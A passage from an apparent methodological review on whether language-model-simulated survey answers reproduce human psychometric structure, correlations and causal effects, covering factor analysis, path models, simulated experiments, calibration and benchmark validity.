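where the loading is now how much the answer changes for each unit of the factor. They then fit the model to both groups at once and add restrictions one at a time:

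1. The same items belong to the same factors (*configural* invariance).
2. The loadings are also equal (*metric* invariance).
3. The intercepts are also equal (*scalar* invariance).

If a restriction makes the fit clearly worse, the groups differ in that respect. One common rule allows CFI to fall by up to 0.01.

Tests of the relations among constructs need metric invariance. Without it, anxiety might correlate more strongly with resilience in simulated data than in human data only because the simulated anxiety score depends more on certain items. Comparisons of averages also need scalar invariance, which is the only requirement a model fails if it makes everyone half a point more agreeable on one item.

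Zhang and Ma found that more than half of the questions on one personality questionnaire related differently to their traits in models than in people, which is a failure of metric invariance. Other simulations fail at an earlier stage, the factor structure itself. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports that a four-factor model fitted the simulated answers poorly (CFI = 0.83, RMSEA = 0.10, SRMR = 0.10), even though their medians were close to those of real answers. Equal loadings would mean little in that case, because the simulated answers don't have the factors the loadings refer to.

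### Which scales merge

In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had five models simulate students answering the Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire. Its 44 items measure intrinsic value (how interesting and important students find a subject), confidence in their own ability, test anxiety, study strategies and self-regulation. Each model simulated about 1,000 students, with details such as age, country and field of study, and 606 to 984 remained per model after cleaning. The fit figures are for the five-factor model, and the last column shows how many factors an exploratory analysis suggested.

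| | Standard deviation of answers (1–7 scale) | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 1.59–1.85 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52–0.66 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84–1.54 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 7 |
| Mistral Large | 0.74–0.85 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.68–1.11 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 5 |

The five-factor model fitted none of the simulated datasets well. Neither did a four-factor model that combined study strategies with self-regulation, as some researchers do for human data, but combining them hardly made the fit worse. For GPT-4o, χ² rose from 4,789 to 4,796, which could easily be due to chance, so its answers contained almost no evidence that the two constructs were separate. In two studies of real students, the constructs correlated at 0.83 and 0.64.

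Claude's answers had the expected number of factors, but the items grouped differently than expected. Intrinsic value, study strategies and self-regulation mostly merged into one factor, and four items about memorising and repeating material grouped with test anxiety. Gemini's answers were similar. Vogelsmeier and colleagues find the link between memorising and test anxiety reasonable, since students memorise for tests, but they offered that explanation after seeing the result. It would be more convincing if real students' answers showed the same grouping.

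Vogelsmeier and colleagues consider Gemini the most promising model, partly because its answers varied most. However, the other four scales together predicted 98% of the variation in Gemini's self-regulation scores, so that scale added almost no information. The average for all five scales was 92%. They acknowledge that such figures are far higher than in real data.

The poor fit itself is weaker evidence against the models, because the study had no human sample and real students' answers might fit badly too. An earlier study of students in Singapore found eight factors.

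All five models are now outdated, but newer ones have similar problems. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on a benchmark that *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also uses. The benchmark contains the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items, grouped into 12 subscales, about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change. On average, the models' answers exceeded the HTMT limit of 0.85 for 67% of the pairs of subscales within the same questionnaire. The human answers exceeded it for 4 of 12 pairs (33%), and only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, matched that rate. Since human answers also exceed the limit, the human rate is a fairer standard than the limit.

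*Plausible but Not Valid* proposes two causes. In "persona-collapse", a model treats a detailed description as a single trait, such as "hardworking", and answers every work question accordingly. A model may also give a number early, such as 4 for positive statements, and repeat it for items with similar wording. The second cause is a method effect, and asking each question in a separate conversation should reduce it.

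The same paper reports that the factor structure of the job-performance items was preserved, although it uses two of their subscales as its example of persona-collapse. These can both be true because a factor analysis can still assign items to the correct subscales when they correlate at 0.70 within a subscale and 0.60 across subscales, even though HTMT, the ratio of the across-subscale correlation to the within-subscale one, is 0.86.

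### Distinct scales with the wrong relations

Simulated scales can also pass the usual tests of distinctness even when the relations among them are wrong. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people adopt technology if they find it useful and easy to use. They asked 248 people and four models from 2023 and 2024 about Amazon's product recommendations, using thirteen items that measured usefulness, ease of use and the intention to keep buying from Amazon.

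Each model produced 500 sets of answers. For each set, the researchers chose an item at random, gave it a random answer, and had the model answer the remaining items in random order, with all earlier answers in view. The model received no description of a person, so differences between the simulated respondents came from the first answer and the order of the items.

Every model except Llama 2 passed the tests of convergent validity, and all four models met the Fornell–Larcker criterion for discriminant validity. GPT-4o's loadings were higher than GPT-3.5's, which the paper treats as a sign of better validity. They were also higher than people's on 12 of the 13 items. But convergent validity is easy to achieve when items are near-paraphrases. For example, one item here is about whether it is easy to understand how to use the recommendations, and another is about whether it is easy to learn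 how to use them.

The relations between the constructs are more revealing. The labels in the paper's correlation tables appear to be in the wrong order, so the table below uses the order that matches the paper's other results.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use and intention | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Usefulness and intention | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
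| Ease of use and usefulness | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Ease of use and intention had the strongest relation among people but the weakest for every model except GPT-4o. The Fornell–Larcker criterion can't detect this because it only requires the constructs to be distinct, and correlations that are too weak make it easier to meet.

### How much the model knows about each person

Scales are more likely to merge if the model has little information that would separate them. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research*, compared three kinds of information, using GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B:

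- transcripts of interviews in which people answered 32 open questions about their childhood, work, friendships and fears, which took 34 minutes on average
- five short sentences about an invented person, such as "I listen to metal music"
- five adjectives for one Big Five trait, all at the same intensity, such as "extremely friendly" and "extremely energetic"

The models used each description to answer a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five. When they used the interviews, the models' scores correlated with people's own scores at 0.36 to 0.64, depending on the trait and the model.

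The researchers then compared about 300 simulated respondents per method with 1,559 other people. The factor models fitted the interview and short-sentence data about as well as the human data, and the adjective data slightly worse. Each Big Five trait has three narrower facets, but with the two less detailed kinds of description, short sentences and adjectives, some estimated correlations between facets were above 1. Such impossible values can occur when an analysis can't separate two factors. This problem was mostly absent from the interview data.

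A prompt that describes someone as extremely friendly also describes them as extremely energetic, so the model has little basis for separating sociability from energy, two facets of extraversion. More generally, if a model's answers are linear best guesses from m facts, they can vary in at most m independent ways, so a factor analysis can find no more than m factors.

The facts also have to be relevant. Vogelsmeier and colleagues cite a study by Petrov and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered more like humans when given generic descriptions than when given specific demographic profiles.

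A model given interview transcripts can take the relations among constructs from them. If sociable people also describe energetic lives, a model that interprets each transcript accurately will reproduce the correlation even if it has not learned that the two traits usually go together. Reproducing human correlations from interviews is therefore better evidence that a model can interpret what people say than that it has learned how traits are related.

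Wang and colleagues also compared loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² · Σb²)

where a and b are the human and simulated loadings. Values above 0.95 count as good similarity. All three methods scored high, but the researchers caution that the measure is lenient. Suppose three items have human loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and simulated loadings of 0.9 each. The coefficient is 0.96, although the simulation has lost every difference between the items.

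Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, also used interviews and concluded that models matched people's answers to individual items but failed to reproduce the test's structure. They had 19 employees of after-school programmes answer 15 items about why they exercise. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered as each person. The correlations between the models' answers and people's ranged from 0.50 to 0.73 and were higher when the prompt included the interview. But they were at least 0.50 even when the prompt had no information about the person, so much of the correlation must come from predicting which items people in general agree with.

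The conclusion about structure does not follow from the results, which include no factor analysis. (Nineteen people would be too few for one.) It rests on errors in a single combined score:

2 × (valuing the benefits) + enjoyment − guilt − 2 × (pressure from others)

where each term is a person's average on one subscale. The models' averages were too high on the first two subscales and too low on the others, and this formula adds such errors together. If each average is half a point too extreme, the score is off by 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 3 points, even if every correlation is perfect. Zhang and colleagues therefore found a problem with accuracy that may have nothing to do with relations.

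### Negative wording and low variability

A model's tendency to agree with statements can split one scale in two and merge others. Suppose a trait and this tendency each account for 40% of the variation in every answer. Two items about the trait worded in the same direction will correlate at 0.8. Two worded in opposite directions will correlate at 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 after the researcher reverses the scoring of one. Items about two unrelated traits will correlate at 0.4 if they are worded in the same direction.

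The learning questionnaire has four reverse-worded items, such as one about not really listening to the teacher. For GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral, answers to these items did not group with answers to the other items on the same scales. Claude and Gemini did better, which probably contributed to their clearer factors.

Wang and colleagues tested the five-factor structure using facet scores. Each facet in their personality questionnaire has two positively and two negatively worded items, so a tendency to agree largely cancels out in the scores. This may be one reason their results look better than those of Sühr and colleagues, who found no clean five-factor structure in older models' answers.

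Negative emotion is a separate problem from reversed wording. In the exercise study, the models made their largest errors on items with words such as "ashamed", "failure" and "restless". People answered these items near the middle of the scale, while the models' answers were more extreme.

Low variability distorts factors too. Suppose answers to two items would correlate at 0.5 on a fine scale, but a model only answers 5 or 6, each half the time. If the underlying opinions are normally distributed, the correlation falls to 0.33. If the model instead answers 6 to one item 90% of the time and to the other 50%, the correlation between the items can't exceed 0.33. Items with similar averages may then group together regardless of their content. GPT-4o's answers to the learning questionnaire were vulnerable to this, with standard deviations of only 0.52 to 0.66.

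### Familiar and unfamiliar questionnaires

The learning questionnaire has been in wide use since 1990, but its scales merged in the simulated data, so familiarity with a published questionnaire evidently isn't enough for a model to reproduce its structure. When a model does reproduce a known structure, though, familiarity may explain it.

In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) therefore tested GPT-4o on a new scale as well as established ones. The details here come from a summary, also titled *Beyond Words*, by Symanto, a company that sells psychological AI. The researchers created 7,290 personas by varying gender, life stage, education, income, cultural background and the Big Five traits. On a 24-item questionnaire about autonomy, competence and relatedness, GPT-4o reproduced the six factors that earlier researchers had found in people from four countries, with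 every item on the correct factor.

The new 40-item version added two needs, excitement and transcendence (connection to something larger than oneself). GPT-4o's answers formed ten clear factors, with a CFI of 0.998 and an RMSEA of 0.041. The model could not have memorised this structure, and Chulvi and colleagues conclude that it applies consistent "implicit theories" about how people with certain characteristics would answer.

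The result is good evidence of consistency, but a model could sort items about excitement and transcendence by their wording alone. GPT-4o also answered the 64 items in six requests per persona, and seeing about 11 items at once may have made its answers more consistent. A near-perfect fit doesn't show that real people would separate the ten factors so cleanly.

The results for human values were more mixed. Shalom Schwartz's theory predicts which values are compatible and which conflict. GPT-4o reproduced seven of nine compatibilities but only seven of twelve conflicts. According to Symanto, the missing conflicts involved social change and minority worldviews, and the researchers attribute their absence to a bias towards mainstream views. Wording might also contribute, because compatible values often sound alike, whereas conflicting ones need not sound like opposites. A model may therefore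 need to know more about people to get the conflicts right.

Cultural background had almost no effect on the personas' needs or values. A model that applied one theory of human needs to everyone would produce this result. To find out whether that theory is right, researchers could give the new 40-item scale to people in several countries and test measurement invariance between each group and its simulated counterpart.

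## Tests of causal structure

A simulated questionnaire can have clearly separate scales with the right correlations between them and still provide no evidence that the model understands causal relations between constructs, such as anxiety and sleep. Borsboom's causal account of validity concerned a different relation, between an attribute and the scores on its own test.

### Three causal models with the same correlations

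Suppose money worries (X) correlate at 0.6 with anxiety (M), anxiety correlates at 0.5 with poor sleep (Y), and money worries correlate at 0.3 with poor sleep. At least three causal models fit these figures:

- Money worries make people anxious, and anxiety keeps them awake (X → M → Y).
- Poor sleep makes people anxious, and anxious people worry about money (Y → M → X).
- Anxiety causes both the money worries and the poor sleep (X ← M → Y).

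In all three, anxiety is the only link between the other two variables, so if the relations are straight lines, money worries and poor sleep should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. All three also imply that money worries and poor sleep are unrelated among people who are equally anxious. The *partial correlation* measures this:

(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0

Surveying a million more people would not help us choose among the three models, but the correlations do rule out some others. For example, if money worries and poor sleep each caused anxiety and had no other connection, they would not correlate with each other.

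Suppose a treatment lowers people's anxiety by one standard deviation and has no direct effect on anything else. The table shows the average changes that result, also in standard deviations.

| Causal model | Money worries | Poor sleep |
|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | 0 | −0.5 |
| Y → M → X | −0.6 | 0 |
| X ← M → Y | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Sleep improves in the first and third models but not in the second. To distinguish the first from the third, we also have to measure money worries.

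Learning that someone is calm is different from calming her down. If all we know about a stranger is that her anxiety is one standard deviation below average, we should expect her money worries to be 0.6 standard deviations below average and her sleep problems 0.5, whichever causal model is true. Researchers who tell a language model to answer as "a calm person" give it this kind of information, so its answers can be exactly right even if it reverses every cause and effect.

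### Path models fitted to simulated answers

A path model has arrows, which can make it look like a test of causes. But the researcher draws the arrows, and the computer only estimates a coefficient for each one. In the example, a researcher who believes the first model would regress poor sleep on both anxiety and money worries:

coefficient for anxiety = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.5

coefficient for money worries = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0

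Reversing every arrow would give the same coefficients (0.6 and 0.5 along the chain and 0 for the direct path) and an equally good fit. Since the coefficients come entirely from the correlations, any simulation that reproduces the correlations will also reproduce the path model.

In *LLM-Mirror*, an early study of this kind, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) used *partial least squares structural equation modelling*, which they describe as a causal analysis method. It combines the items for each construct into a weighted score and then runs regressions along the arrows. Their first dataset came from 1,511 Spanish internet users, and the path model related five opinions about online advertising to people's general attitude towards it. GPT-4o answered the attitude questions for each person. In one version it received the person's age, gender and real answers about the five opinions. In another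 it received a character sketch that a language model had written from that information, and in a third it received only age and gender.

| Path to attitude from | People | Real answers | Character sketch | Age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Credibility | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Economic value | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Intrusiveness | −0.16 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
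| Clutter | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

With the real answers or the sketch, all five coefficients had the right sign and most were close in size. But the correlations among the five opinions came from real people, so GPT-4o only had to supply their relations with attitude. The failure in the last column is no more informative, because GPT-4o could infer almost nothing from age and gender about who enjoyed advertisements and who hated them.

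Kim and colleagues used the second dataset, from 675 customers of German cooperative banks, to test GPT-4o when it had to supply more of the relations itself. When GPT-4o received each customer's answers about the bank's likeability and competence, their trust in it and their satisfaction, it put the four paths to loyalty in the right order. They then withheld the trust and satisfaction answers, so that GPT-4o had to produce those too.

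| Path | People | Real answers | Character sketch | Demographics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust to satisfaction | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Trust to loyalty | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Satisfaction to loyalty | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Likeability to loyalty | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

Among real customers, trust predicted loyalty more strongly than satisfaction did. In GPT-4o's answers, satisfaction was by far the strongest predictor, even when GPT-4o had only the customers' demographics, so that relation must have come largely from GPT-4o itself.

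The negative coefficients for likeability look like a serious mistake, but they concern only the direct path. Likeability can also be related to loyalty through trust and satisfaction. For real customers, all the routes together give

0.16 + 0.39 × 0.40 + 0.36 × 0.22 + 0.39 × 0.44 × 0.22 ≈ 0.43

The same sum is 0.31 when GPT-4o had the real answers and 0.34 when it had the sketch. GPT-4o therefore did connect likeability with loyalty, but almost entirely through satisfaction. A bank that relied on the simulation would try to raise customer satisfaction, while one that relied on the human data would try to win customers' trust. Neither dataset shows that these efforts would work, because customers who are loyal for some other reason, such as a family connection, may also report more trust and satisfaction.

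Path coefficients can be a stricter test of the correlations themselves, because a modest error in one correlation can change which variable appears to matter. For example, if two predictors correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.5 and 0.4 with an outcome, their path coefficients are 0.5 and 0. If the 0.4 rises to 0.5, both coefficients become 0.28.

Kwon and colleagues used the same technique on a path model that combines protection motivation theory, which explains when people act against a threat, with motivated consumer innovativeness, which concerns their reasons for buying new products. The simulated respondents had the demographics and psychological traits of real panel members. Several key path coefficients matched those in the human data, but the match varied across constructs. Kwon and colleagues recommend the method for testing a survey's design before collecting human data.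 This use is sensible because it doesn't require the path model's causal arrows to be right.

### Misinformation and the people we talk to

Regression weights can show which facts about a person a model relies on. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used three surveys about false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. Two surveys were American, on health (486 people) and climate change (377), and one was South Korean, on pandemic politics (708). Various language models received each person's demographics, attitudes, habits and *personal network*, which means facts about the people that person discusses things with. In separate prompts, the models rated how accurate each claim was and how willing the person would be to share it.

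| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and sharing, correlation: people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Belief and sharing, correlation: simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief that the profile predicts: people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief that the profile predicts: simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |

People sometimes share a claim they don't believe because it is funny or helps them fit in, but the simulated answers mostly failed to separate believing from sharing. Part of this difference between people and models comes from the analysis. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all the models before computing these figures, which cancels out much of the random variation in each model's answers, while every human answer came from one person. For example, if a profile predicted 40% of the variation in each model's answers and the rest was independent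 noise, it would predict 0.40/(0.40 + 0.60/10) ≈ 87% of the variation in the average of ten models. Other studies of simulated respondents found similar exaggeration, but its size here is hard to interpret.

The network result is more informative. When Choi and colleagues removed the network variables from the regressions, predictions of people's answers became clearly worse, but predictions of the simulated answers hardly changed. The models relied on attitudes and habits, such as trust in science and social media use. Averaging could hide a network effect only if different models used the same network facts in opposite ways.

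The position of the facts in the prompt may have been a problem in Suchecki and Florès's study, but it does not seem to be the reason here. Choi and colleagues tried putting the network facts first and last, and the results changed little. They suggest that networks are hard to use because their meaning depends on several people at once, and because texts about misinformation discuss them less. In 42,583 pieces of written reasoning, the models often mentioned political leaning and trust in science but seldom mentioned networks, which supports this explanation but does not establish it.

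Even perfect regression weights would not show that a model correctly represents whether friends change each other's beliefs. People also choose friends who already agree with them, and either process would make network variables predict belief. To separate the two, researchers would have to change whom people talk to or what their friends tell them.

### How GPT models link depressive symptoms

In another study, the direction of GPT-4's inferences looks like evidence about causes. Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, had GPT-4 read short essays in which 955 people described whether they had been depressed. GPT-4 first scored the symptoms each essay mentioned, then estimated the rest of the nine symptoms on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire. Its total scores correlated at 0.70 with people's own PHQ-9 answers and at about 0.81 with the ratings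 of two experts, who agreed with each other at 0.83. GPT-5's scores matched people's own answers less closely than GPT-4's did.

The correlations among GPT-4's symptom scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, compared with 0.38 to 0.78 in people's own answers. Most of GPT-4's correlations were similar to people's, but it related suicidal thoughts too weakly to the other symptoms and restlessness or slowed movement too strongly. GPT-4 scored suicidal thoughts fairly well when an essay mentioned them but had trouble inferring them otherwise. Its results for suicidal thoughts may reflect caution more than ignorance, since someone may know that suicidal thoughts often accompany low mood and still hesitate to attribute them to a writer who mentions only low mood.

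Ganesan and colleagues then used regressions to predict GPT-4's score for each unmentioned symptom from its scores for the mentioned ones. Its scores for mentioned sleep problems predicted its estimates of fatigue (0.18) and appetite problems (0.24), but its scores for mentioned fatigue and appetite problems did not predict its estimate of sleep problems. Loss of interest predicted low mood (0.60) and vice versa (0.49). The paper presents these results as hypotheses about how symptoms work.

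The asymmetry in the first result could arise even if GPT-4 doesn't know that bad sleep causes tiredness and not the reverse. The two directions come from different essays, because one regression uses essays that don't mention fatigue and the other uses essays that don't mention sleep. Differences in how often people mention each symptom, and in how much its scores vary, can produce such an asymmetry. A writer who complains about sleep may also describe a draining week, from which GPT-4 could have inferred fatigue.

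To find out what GPT-4 used, researchers would have to edit the essays, for example by replacing "I sleep well" with "I barely sleep" and changing nothing else. This would show whether that sentence affects a score, but not whether GPT-4 treats poor sleep as the cause, because an effect can also be evidence for its cause. For example, a doctor who sees a rash may infer measles without thinking that rashes cause measles.

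### Simulated experiments

In an experiment, researchers change something and measure what follows, so having a model simulate experiments comes closer to a causal test. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. They had GPT-4, a 2023 model, answer as people with various profiles who had read the material from each condition. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers in two conditions. Across 476 effects, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. For unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have read about, the correlation was 0.90.

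Ashokkumar and colleagues published a later version in *Nature* in 2026, with almost 120,000 participants. The correlation was again high for studies that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of expert forecasters. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4 ranked the treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real effects. Combining its forecasts with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

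These exaggerated effects need a different explanation from exaggerated correlations. Random errors in people's answers weaken correlations, but they do not systematically change the difference between two group averages. Real participants may skim. If half of them took in nothing from a message, its average effect would be half as large, and GPT-4's forecast could be right for the other half. GPT-4 might also overestimate how easily a short text changes people's minds. Comparing its forecasts with the answers of participants who passed a reading check would help separate these explanations.

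A simulation can predict individual answers accurately but fail to reproduce treatment effects. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) cites a set of 11 behavioural economics experiments in which simulations of particular people gave accurate individual answers but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects. If a treatment shifts answers by 0.2 standard deviations and half the participants receive it, it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in answers, so a model could ignore the treatment completely and lose almost no accuracy.

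Simulations may also find effects that don't exist. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite research by Cui and colleagues on 156 studies in psychology and management. Depending on the language model, simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be almost no evidence of a human effect, because it would be about as likely without one as with one. Some of the human studies were probably too small to detect real effects, so the 83% slightly overstates the rate of false positives. But a simulation can have thousands of respondents with nearly identical answers, so even a trivial difference between conditions can be statistically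 significant.

GPT-4 was also worse at predicting interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* reports that it recovered 76% of the main effects in 154 of these experiments but only 47% of the interactions. A model can guess that a persuasive message will persuade with little knowledge of causes, but to predict an interaction it has to know for whom, or under what conditions, the message will work.

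### What else changes when a prompt changes

In a human experiment, random assignment makes the groups differ only in the treatment and by chance. A simulated participant is defined only by the prompt, so the model has to fill in whatever the prompt omits, and those details may depend on the treatment.

Gui and Toubia varied the price of each of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the regular price and asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to fill in other facts about the situation. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. These are reasonable guesses about real shops, where expensive products tend to have expensive competitors. But a researcher who wants to know the effect of a price rise needs the competing product's price to stay the same.

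In symbols, let p be the price, Y the decision to buy, and u everything that the prompt leaves open. The simulation gives

E[Y | p] = Σ E[Y | p, u] · P(u | p)

while the experiment needs

E[Y | do(p)] = Σ E[Y | p, u] · P(u)

where both sums run over the possible values of u, and do(p) means that someone sets the price from outside. The only difference is whether u depends on p. A model that knows exactly how shoppers respond to every combination of prices can therefore still give the wrong answer.

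The model's answers were also wrong. When about 1,000 Americans said whether they would buy the same products, their demand fell as prices rose, but the simulated demand first rose with the price and then fell. Brand and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern and, according to Hullman and colleagues, considered it promising because it left room for discoveries about consumers. Gui and Toubia's results suggest instead that the model was simulating a different shop at each price.

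Adding demographic facts about the customers to the prompt helped but did not solve the problem. Adding the rival's price creates another, because it draws attention to something that many shoppers never check. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including how the researchers vary the price, which improved the results for every model they tested. This would be bad practice with human participants, who might try to give the answers they think the researcher wants, and a language model could do something similar. But without this information, the prompt doesn't make clear whether the price is an observation or an intervention.

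An instruction to answer as "a calm person" has the same ambiguity. Only a prompt that explains why the person's anxiety is low can show whether the model would give a different answer about a treatment.

The ambiguity evidently did not prevent GPT-4 from predicting the survey experiments well. Most of those treatments were texts or similar material, and we can probably infer less about a person's circumstances from a text they read than about a shop from a price it charges.

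### When simulated studies can support causal claims

Researchers often justify simulation by showing that a model reproduces some human results, then use it without human data in a related setting. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploring ideas, but they argue that it can't rule out systematic errors in the new setting, however good the match was in the old one. The price experiments illustrate this, since success with persuasive messages would have been a poor reason to trust the simulated demand curves.

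They prefer *statistical calibration*, which keeps some human participants and uses them to correct the simulation:

estimated effect = simulated effect in a large sample + (human effect − simulated effect for the same people)

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people and gives an effect of 8 points. In a randomised experiment with 400 real people, the effect is 4, but it is 7 when the model simulates the same 400. Adding the difference between the real and simulated effects to the first result gives an estimate of 8 + (4 − 7) = 5. If the 400 are a random sample of the population that the 10,000 represent, the model's errors cancel out on average, even if its simulated effect is badly wrong.

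The benefit is precision, and its size depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With a very large simulated sample and the best weight on the model's predictions, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and real answers within each condition. A correlation of 0.4, about what the best models achieved in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, would reduce the variance by 16%, equivalent to having 19% more participants. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several such methods improve precision and how to divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

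Calibration makes a causal claim about people trustworthy without requiring trust in the model, so an accurate calibrated estimate is not evidence that the model understands the effect. The size of the correction is better evidence of whether it does. In the example, the model's effect for the 400 people was 7 and the human effect was 4, so the model exaggerated the effect by 75%.

### What a causal test would need

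Suppose a randomised trial of a therapy for anxiety is about to end and has also measured sleep, money worries, loneliness and several other outcomes. Before anyone publishes the results, researchers could ask a language model to simulate the participants at the end of the trial. The trial supplies a known causal effect for each outcome to compare with the simulation, and the results can't be in the model's training data.

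Researchers should use two kinds of prompt. One describes people who happen to have low anxiety. The other explains that a trial randomly assigned people to a therapy for anxiety, and states how much their anxiety fell. If poor sleep causes anxiety and not the reverse, the people in the first prompt should sleep better than average, but the therapy in the second should leave sleep unchanged unless it affects sleep in some other way. A model that predicts the same difference in sleep for both prompts is treating the correlation between anxiety and sleep as an effect of anxiety on sleep.

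Therapies often work in other ways. A course that reduces anxiety might also teach people to go to bed at regular hours. The right standard is therefore the effect the trial measured on each outcome, rather than an effect calculated from a causal diagram in which the therapy changes only anxiety.

Kutzner and colleagues propose scoring such comparisons by whether the simulated and human effects have the same sign, by the ratio of their sizes, and by whether the effect differs between subgroups as it does among people. They also discuss running the same simulated person through both conditions. This removes many differences between the groups, but they argue that the design needs validation. Nobody can observe a real person both with and without the therapy at the same moment, so human data can confirm average effects but not the effect on an individual.

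Outcomes that therapy should not change are as important to test as outcomes it should change. A model that only distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones would predict that therapy improves everything, and it would be mostly right in a trial where most outcomes improved. The most useful tests use outcomes that correlate with anxiety but do not respond to the treatment. Height would be too easy a test because therapy obviously does not affect it.

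Showing that an outcome did not change requires a large trial. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, so a result of zero is compatible with a small real effect. With 800 in each group, the margin is about 0.1. Researchers should decide in advance how large a predicted change would count as an error.

Testing a model on unpublished results prevents it from repeating a known answer, but it can still generalise from similar trials. If a hundred published trials report that therapy for anxiety improves sleep, a model can predict the next result without representing why the therapy has that effect. The average result of those earlier trials would make a good baseline. The model's forecasts would be most informative where the new treatment combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, because few earlier trials would be similar enough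 to average.

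## Correlations among test scores across many AI models

The studies so far mostly correlated answers across people, real or simulated. Correlating scores across AI models, with each model as one test-taker, instead tests what the benchmarks measure. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, the models should rank in much the same order on both, and in a different order on a benchmark that measures something else.

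Few benchmark developers have checked this thoroughly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested, so about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Of all the papers, 53% presented evidence of construct validity, 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

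The 53% is generous because the reviewers counted papers that only suggested their design captured what users want. All the figures are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also excludes benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, as one example. They accept it as a generally valid test of school maths but want more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Researchers could support that broader interpretation by showing that GSM8K's ranking of models is closer to the rankings from other reasoning benchmarks than to those from factual knowledge benchmarks, for example.

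### Benchmarks with the same label

Desai and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 56 benchmarks, using 53 models. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They sorted the benchmarks into four abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven aspects of safety, such as refusing harmful requests.

The researchers then dropped eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the best models from average ones, and on the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. The instructions for one of these limited replies to a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers computed the rank correlation between the models' scores.

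The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.29 higher when they tested the same ability than when they tested the same aspect of safety. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

Weak agreement between the safety benchmarks doesn't show that they are bad. Desai and colleagues compare them with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate with each other. One of their privacy benchmarks measures whether a model reveals email addresses, and the other measures whether it judges the sensitivity of information as people do. Both seem relevant to privacy, but a developer who reports only one has not shown that a model does well on the other.

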